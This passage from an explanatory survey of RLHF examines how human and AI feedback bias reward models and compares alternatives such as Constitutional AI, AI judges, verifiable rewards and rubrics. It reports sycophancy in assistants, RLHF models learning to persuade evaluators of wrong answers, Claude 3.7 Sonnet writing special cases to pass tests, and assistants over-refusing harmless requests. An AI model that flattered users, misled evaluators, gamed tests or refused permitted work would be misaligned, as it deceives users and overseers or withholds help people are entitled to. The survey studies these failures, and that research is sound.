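*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models that training kept closer to their starting point, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the balance between win rate and distance from the starting model, but overoptimisation continued and may have got worse. Length is therefore only one of the features that these methods exploit.

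The evidence on formatting concerns reward models more than policies. On RM-Bench, the Skywork reward model misjudged responses because of their style. A policy trained with it would probably use more headings and lists, but the benchmark didn't test such a policy. The reward model's bias may not come from human annotators, because some of its training labels probably came from GPT-4.

### Agreeing with the user

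Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also found that, in existing human comparisons, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one. Optimising against the reward models sometimes made responses less truthful.

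*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when this happens. When a prompt states a false belief, the starting model's responses can be divided into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The ideal policy agrees more often than the starting model exactly when the average of exp(reward ÷ β) is higher for the agreeing responses than for the correcting ones.

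Because the exponential gives extra weight to very high rewards, a few responses can determine the outcome. Suppose agreeing responses and corrections are equally common at first, and every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing responses have a reward of 0, but the tenth is charming enough to get 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3, so a developer who checked only average rewards would expect training to reduce agreement. With a β of 2, it does, from 50% to 45%. With a β of 0.5, agreement rises to 85%, because the policy now mostly produces the charming responses.

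Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement by adding false suggestions to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that did not, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

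The reward models therefore favoured the truth more often than not, and optimisation amplified whichever tendency they had. Even so, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT version. These results connect rewards to behaviour more directly than Sharma's, but they don't establish where the bias in the rewards came from, because public reward models are often trained on AI feedback as well as human labels.

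Training before RLHF may also contribute to sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished releases. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Later training includes SFT, so comparisons may not be the only cause. Yao and colleagues also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, so reducing one kind may leave the other.

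Researchers don't agree on what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of defining it in experiments, and points out that the research doesn't test whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A model is clearly at fault if it abandons a correct answer about chemistry, but not necessarily if it changes its view of a poem after hearing the user's opinion.

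### Persuasive wrong answers

An annotator who can't check an answer has to judge how convincing it is. The policy can then earn a higher reward by being right or by sounding right, and sounding right may be easier on difficult questions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) separated the effect of the reward from that of optimisation by training models with two different rewards. One was an imperfect stand-in for correctness, as in ordinary RLHF. The other depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed all its tests. Training on the imperfect reward taught models to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. Training on correctness did this less, which is good evidence that the imperfect reward was responsible, not optimisation alone.

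The second case showed the evaluators' bias. The models trained on correctness gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the models had no incentive to explain their answers well, and evaluators who found the explanations unconvincing often said they were unsure. If those evaluators had been choosing between responses, they would probably have passed over some correct answers.

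Instructions can push the bias in the other direction, as they may have done when InstructGPT hedged about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

### Favoured words

Some assistants use words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than people do. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback contributes to this by running an experiment that imitated the collection of comparisons. Participants tended to prefer versions of a text that contained such words.

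A preference of this kind can be too weak for anyone to notice. If 52% of annotators prefer the version with "delve", two annotators will agree about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. Yet with a β of 0.1, and a model that initially uses the word in half of cases, the ideal policy uses it in 69%. Each response may be good on its own, so readers notice the word only when they see it in thousands of them.

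The experiment on people measures the preference in the labels, and the 69% is a calculation of what optimisation could add. Base models also learn some words from their training text, and annotators' demonstrations can add others. To measure RLHF's contribution, researchers would have to count the words before and after that stage.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

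OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hired annotators' preference for flattery therefore does not fully explain the case.

Users' ratings may be especially prone to this bias. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models will become more sycophantic when people rate responses to their own prompts than when independent annotators rate them, because someone who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They have not tested this. The GPT-4o update fits their suggestion but can't confirm it, since OpenAI changed several things at once.

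OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. The trial measured users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal sycophancy if that approval had caused it.

### Reducing the amplification

A developer can optimise less by raising β or stopping earlier, but this weakens both the bias and the useful effects of training. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove a shared bias. Developers can also train several reward models and trust only the rewards on which they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which this reduced overoptimisation, but models that learn from the same annotators will probably share those annotators' biases.

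Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with the user:

penalty = β × log(average exp(reward ÷ β) of agreeing responses ÷ the same average for correcting ones)

If the result is negative, the developer subtracts nothing. In the earlier example with a β of 0.5, the penalty is 0.86, which brings agreement back from 85% to the original 50%. They prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model.

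They haven't trained a model this way, although they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The correction doesn't remove sycophancy the starting model already had. It also requires a program that can detect agreement, which is hard to detect when a response endorses a belief only by omission or emphasis. The policy may then learn to agree in ways the program misses.

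Developers can also look for the bias before they train a policy. In Shapira's experiments, the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses predicted whether optimisation would increase or reduce sycophancy. Measuring the gap took only 128 responses per question and a reward model to score them. The same test would work for other biases if the developer wrote pairs of responses that differ only in length, confidence or a favoured word. To test for sycophancy, though, the developer has to know which answers are correct. A user who asks whether to leave a secure job to open a restaurant may get an encouraging answer because it is good advice or because people like to hear it, and the developer can't use the test to tell which.

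## Replacing or reducing human labels

Developers can avoid some of these problems by getting the training signal from sources other than paid annotators. A language model can compare the responses, a program can check the answers, or people can write rules once instead of judging thousands of examples. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons because collecting them well takes so much money and organisation.

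### Written principles instead of harm labels

Anthropic's first assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial, because its annotators had rewarded refusals. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this by replacing human judgements of harm with 16 principles. They also wanted people to be able to see what the model was trained to do, which nobody can work out by reading tens of thousands of labels.

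The first stage produces demonstrations without human writers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi.
2. An instruction asks the model to point out what is harmful in its answer.
3. Another instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.
4. The model repeats the critique and the rewrite, for four revisions in all, each time with a principle drawn at random.

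Supervised fine-tuning then trains a base model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If this model gives the first response a 0.7 probability of being the better one, the reward model trains towards 0.7 rather than 1. The rest of the procedure is the same as in RLHF.

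AI feedback replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the comparisons. People also did the unpleasant work of writing 42,496 of the harmful prompts, by trying to get a model to produce harmful text.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF model at the same level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison was uneven. The annotators who labelled the RLHF model's training data had picked the less harmful response, while a different group of workers in the final test was told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF model was therefore marked down for evasiveness that its own annotators had rewarded, and human labels collected under the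 new instruction might have closed much of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a few principles can replace a large set of harm labels, but not that a model applies the same instruction better than people do.

A model can also be overoptimised against AI feedback. After too much training, the model scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help. With human labels, the same change could have required new annotation.

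### AI and human comparisons head to head

In a fairer test, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023) trained two reward models on the same pairs of responses, one with human labels and the other with AI labels. They then used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model. A larger PaLM 2 model produced the AI labels by writing a short explanation of which response was better, then giving the probability that each was the better one.

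| What human evaluators judged | RLHF | AI feedback | RLHF, adjusted for length | AI feedback, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the SFT model's | 73% | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful reply better than the SFT model's | 64% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Reply harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% | 78% | 91% |

When evaluators directly compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback, they preferred the AI-feedback models 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, which is effectively a tie. The AI-feedback models did better on harmlessness, but evaluators in that test marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, so a useless refusal would have counted as harmless.

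These results support using AI feedback in place of crowdworkers' labels on fairly simple tasks, but they don't show that adding AI feedback to human labels helps. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label, the resulting policy did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

The researchers also report that the large PaLM 2 model agreed with human choices on summaries 78% of the time, which they compare with 73% to 77% agreement between people. But they tested the model only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. Two people would probably also agree more often on those pairs, so the model may still be a less reliable judge than a second annotator.

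Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model. In their direct version, a language model reads each new response during training and gives probabilities for scores from 1 to 10. The reward is the average

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

which they then rescale to run from −1 to 1. If the model gives 7 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 7.5. This avoids a problem with human comparisons, which become out of date as the policy changes. Evaluators preferred summaries from this version to those from a policy trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. For helpful replies, the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy, and training still improved on that policy, with a win rate of 66%.

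### Biases of AI judges

AI judges can favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, swapping the order, and counted how often the model chose the same position both times. The largest PaLM 2 model did so for 18% of pairs and the smallest for 56%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so position influenced the smallest model more than content did. In these cases, the largest model usually chose the first summary, while the smaller ones usually chose the second.

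Averaging a model's labels over both orders of the two responses cancels its position bias, but the result is uninformative if the model's preference depended only on order. For example, if the model gives whichever response comes first a probability of 0.8, each response averages 0.5 and the label doesn't indicate which is better. Order seems to affect most human choices much less.

Length can also bias AI judgements. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses. They found that one model's win rate was about 23% when it was told to be brief and about 64% when it was told to be wordy. A statistical correction for length narrowed this gap to about ten points. Training on such judgements without a correction would probably produce longer answers, as with human labels.

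AI judges can also prefer their own writing. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly. People don't have this bias when they judge a model's responses, so AI feedback can introduce a new fault.

Many AI judges have also learned from human labels. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues used a model trained with RLHF on helpfulness as the judge that reasoned before choosing. Such a judge can pass annotators' biases to a new model, even if nobody labels anything for that model. But not every judge has been through RLHF. Lee's PaLM 2 judges had only been trained to follow instructions, and some of Bai's were base models. These judges can still pick up biases from demonstrations or pretraining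 text.

### What a comparison costs

Lee and colleagues calculated the price of an AI comparison at 2023 rates, when GPT-4 cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens written. Comparing two summaries took 830 tokens of input and 61 of output, and the judge had to do it twice to cancel position bias:

2 × (0.830 × $0.03 + 0.061 × $0.06) = $0.057

Google's human annotation service charged about 11 cents per 50 words. If a post and its two summaries contain 300 words, a human comparison cost

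(300 ÷ 50) × $0.11 = $0.66

or nearly 12 times as much.

Much of this saving would remain even if the AI judge reversed a fifth of its labels at random. Collecting 2.8 times as many labels to make up for these errors would raise the effective price to 16 cents.

The cost gap is larger for expert work. At the same rates, running a judge twice, with 4,000 tokens read and 500 written each time, costs 30 cents, compared with $15 for five minutes of a doctor's time. But a developer still needs some doctors to check whether the judge's decisions are good.

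### Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's principles have grown from a list into a long document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. Its listed authors include several Claude models.

Anthropic says it uses this constitution at various stages of training. Claude writes documents that help later models learn what the constitution says, conversations where the constitution might be relevant, and responses that follow it. Claude also ranks possible responses, so the principles can shape both demonstrations and comparisons. In one set of experiments, Anthropic trained a base model on machine-written documents, including fictional stories and texts about who Claude is, before fine-tuning it on a small set of chats.

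OpenAI has published its own rules, the Model Spec, since 2024. In deliberative alignment, a method it introduced that year, a model receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second model, also given the rules, filters the results. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on the remaining examples without the rules in the prompt, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. During reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers. People still have to write the rules, but they don't have to write or label the answers. OpenAI has briefly described the grading used for GPT-6 Astra, without specifying whether it still works this way.

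### Asking the public for principles

Bai and colleagues say that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger set of stakeholders should develop future ones. Ali and colleagues object that fixing principles in advance bypasses human disagreement. If annotators split 60–40 over a political joke, their labels at least record the split, which would be lost if a fixed rule against offensive jokes replaced them.

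In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions, to help write a constitution for an AI. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own, using software that groups people who vote alike. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers kept statements with broad support across the groups, merged similar ones and reworded them as principles.

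About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the assistant accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do instead of what it should avoid.

The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of stereotypes. On contentious topics, it more often recast the question in a positive way instead of refusing. But BBQ is based on stereotypes in the United States, so it can't show how people elsewhere would judge the model.

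The process also dropped the most divisive statements. For example, one group wanted the AI to put individual liberty before collective welfare, and another wanted it to prioritise marginalised communities. Neither rule had enough support across groups to be included in the constitution. This is a defensible way to write rules that most people can accept, but it doesn't settle how the model should respond when a user asks about these subjects, so the response depends on the judge that applies the constitution.

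In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input. In 2025, it published a survey of about 1,000 people from several countries, who ranked responses to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with those implied by its Model Spec and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, it adopted some changes to the Model Spec and rejected or postponed others. It reported the changes, but not how a model trained on the new version differed from one trained on the old.

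In both projects, the company made the final decision. Public input can show where a developer's rules differ from what people want, but 1,000 participants can't represent every country, and they can't make the developer follow their advice.

### Automatic checks for mathematics and code

Verifiable rewards come from a program instead of a judge. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so an annotator's taste for long or confident explanations doesn't affect the reward.

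One common training method samples several answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If the 16 answers are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

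In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained R1-Zero from a base model without any demonstrations, using rewards for correct answers and correctly formatted reasoning. Accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1, the version it released to users, DeepSeek added several thousand demonstrations. It also used reward models based on human preferences for general requests, where the automatic checks couldn't measure quality.

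A model's test scores can rise even if it didn't learn from the checks. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random, and its accuracy on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The Qwen model probably already had useful habits, such as reasoning in code, that almost any reinforcement learning brought out.

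Checks can also have gaps, and a model can overoptimise against them as it can against a reward model. If a program only has to pass ten known tests, a model can earn the full reward by writing code that handles only those ten inputs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote special cases to pass tests instead of solving the general problem.

The biggest limit is coverage. In the public comparisons that Liu and colleagues collected for Skywork, about 33% of requests concerned code and 7.5% mathematics. Most of the others asked for information or advice, and their answers are harder to check automatically. Developers can extend the method a little. In Lambert's example, the request is for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". A developer can generate one poem with this condition in the prompt and one without it, and label the first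 as better. A program can check the first letter of each sentence, but it can't judge whether the poem is good.

### Scoring against rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller questions. Suppose a user asks how to stop taking an antidepressant. A doctor might award 5 points for warning against stopping suddenly and 3 for suggesting a talk with the prescriber, and deduct 8 for a wrong dose. A language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

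reward = points earned ÷ total points available

A response that meets both positive criteria scores 1. One that warns against stopping suddenly but gives a wrong dose scores (5 − 8) ÷ 8, or −0.375, which a developer might raise to 0.

OpenAI compared a similar method with human labels in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). Tong Mu and colleagues wrote simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model estimated whether each was true, and the researchers added a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals. A model trained on human safety labels scored 91.7; it was very safe but refused too many innocent requests.

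The researchers were partly trying to fix a problem caused by unclear instructions. In earlier work on requests about self-harm, annotators had favoured responses that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. A developer can correct this mistake by adding one rule to a rubric, but correcting the labels means collecting many of them again. Somebody still has to notice the mistake first, and a rubric written only by Americans could easily repeat it.

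Rubrics may also work better for ties, meaning questions with several equally good answers. On the ties in RewardBench 2, Liu and colleagues report a score of 90.1 for a rubric-based model with 72 billion parameters and 81.2 for their own 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on comparisons. The rubric model's greater size could explain some of the difference.

Writing a good rubric takes expertise. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, OpenAI had 262 doctors write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Models can draft criteria more cheaply. Liu and colleagues had people rate model-written guidelines for judging 500 pairs, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5. This is encouraging, but people can spot a wrong criterion more easily than a missing one.

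The weights can also hide disagreement. Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed about whether a response should remind users that it came from an AI. A rubric that awards 3 points for the reminder reflects only one side's view, and the final score doesn't show that the psychiatrists disagreed.

### When people cannot judge the answer

So far, the alternatives mostly save money or correct annotators' habits. Bai and colleagues also developed theirs because people won't be able to supervise everything models do if models become better than people at some tasks. Hiring more annotators with the same knowledge won't solve this problem, and in experiments, models trained with RLHF have already learned to persuade evaluators that wrong answers are right.

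Bai and colleagues state that AI judges solve this problem only if their abilities keep up with those of the model they supervise and they remain aligned with what people intended. People have to verify both conditions, which becomes harder as the answers become more difficult. A judge could approve a subtly false proof because it makes the same mistake as the writer, and the annotators would have no independent way to find out.

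Models can help people judge instead of replacing them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human reviewers' critiques 63% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with it made fewer such claims than the model did alone. Model critiques make difficult work easier to check, although the person still has to understand them.

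### People and models labelling together

Liu and colleagues' work on Skywork-Reward-V2 is the most detailed comparison of human, machine and combined labelling. They started with public comparisons of uncertain quality and repeated the following steps eight times:

1. Annotators label a small "gold" set, following strict rules and using search engines and language models.
2. The researchers train a reward model on comparisons labelled by language models, and test it on the gold set.
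3. A program looks for unchecked pairs that resemble those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label these new pairs, with similar pairs from the gold set as examples.

The program fetches more new pairs where the reward model is weaker. If the reward model gives the correct response a probability p of 0.5 or less, the program fetches eight similar pairs. Otherwise it fetches 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four if p is 0.6 and one if p is 0.9. Human effort therefore directs the machine labelling towards the reward model's mistakes. The researchers then used the trained reward models and language models to sort tens of millions of other pairs without human help.

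They report how often each way of labelling agreed with the gold labels:

| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models only | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

The combined method scored much higher than people working alone, but annotators made the gold labels with help from language models, which had often already marked the answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect. The figures therefore measure how well each method reproduces the project's own labelling procedure, rather than how well it matches an independent source of truth. People working without models were at a disadvantage because they lacked the tools used to make the gold labels. The best method was also given examples from the gold set,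 so it could copy that set's conventions.

The reward models provide better evidence, because Liu and colleagues tested them on outside benchmarks. In a small experiment, comparisons filtered by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points, and giving the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9. After eight rounds, the full method scored 83.0, while a version without human guidance scored 74.5. Many of the benchmark labels are machine-made, which if anything should have favoured the version without human guidance.

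This doesn't mean that ordinary human labels are enough, because these annotators contributed most when they had tools for checking facts and code.

People and models also seem to be good at different things. Liu and colleagues compared the combined verdicts of all their language-model judges with their best reward model, which was trained on the jointly curated data. The judges did better on questions with correct answers (89.6 against 87.2 on one benchmark), but the reward model did better at predicting real users' preferences (79.8 against 75.7). It would be sensible to leave most checkable questions to models with tools and save human effort for matters of taste.

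The human work was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced roughly 100,000 labels over about nine months, at 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At the reported 10 to 70 cents each, these would cost between $10,000 and $70,000, although some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. Liu and colleagues suggest that $50,000 could buy 50,000 human labels at 50 cents, 500,000 machine labels at 5 cents and several million automatic checks at a cent each. But the human and machine labels alone would use the whole $50,000, and three million checks would add $30,000.

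Joint labelling does little for people with unusual preferences. In Liu and colleagues' study, over 95% of the comparisons were in English, and annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't judge. The researchers acknowledge that their strict rules make labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences.

### The alternatives against the weaknesses of human labels

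Few of these methods have been tested directly on more than one or two weaknesses, so many of the entries below are inferences from how the methods work.

| Weakness | AI feedback | Automatic checks | Rubrics | Joint labelling | Public input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Much lower per label | Low once the tests exist | Low per label, but experts must write the criteria | Lower than human labels alone | Adds to the cost |
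| Working conditions | Less labelling, but people may still write harmful prompts | Little routine labelling | Less routine labelling, more expert work | Fewer labels, but no protection for those who make them | No direct effect |
| Disagreement | Hidden by the principles | Rare where one answer is correct | Hidden by the criteria and weights | Disputed pairs often discarded | Visible in the votes, but divisive rules may be dropped |
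| Inconsistency | Order and wording can still change the verdict | Almost none | Reduced, if the criteria are clear | Reduced by rules and tools | No direct effect |
| Cultural narrowness | Remains in the judge and the principles | Small for mathematics and code | Depends on who writes the criteria | Remains | Reduced for the groups consulted |
| Shared bias | Partly inherited, with new biases added | Removed, but models can exploit gaps in the tests | Reduced for faults the criteria name | Reduced for checkable facts | Little effect on the judge's biases |
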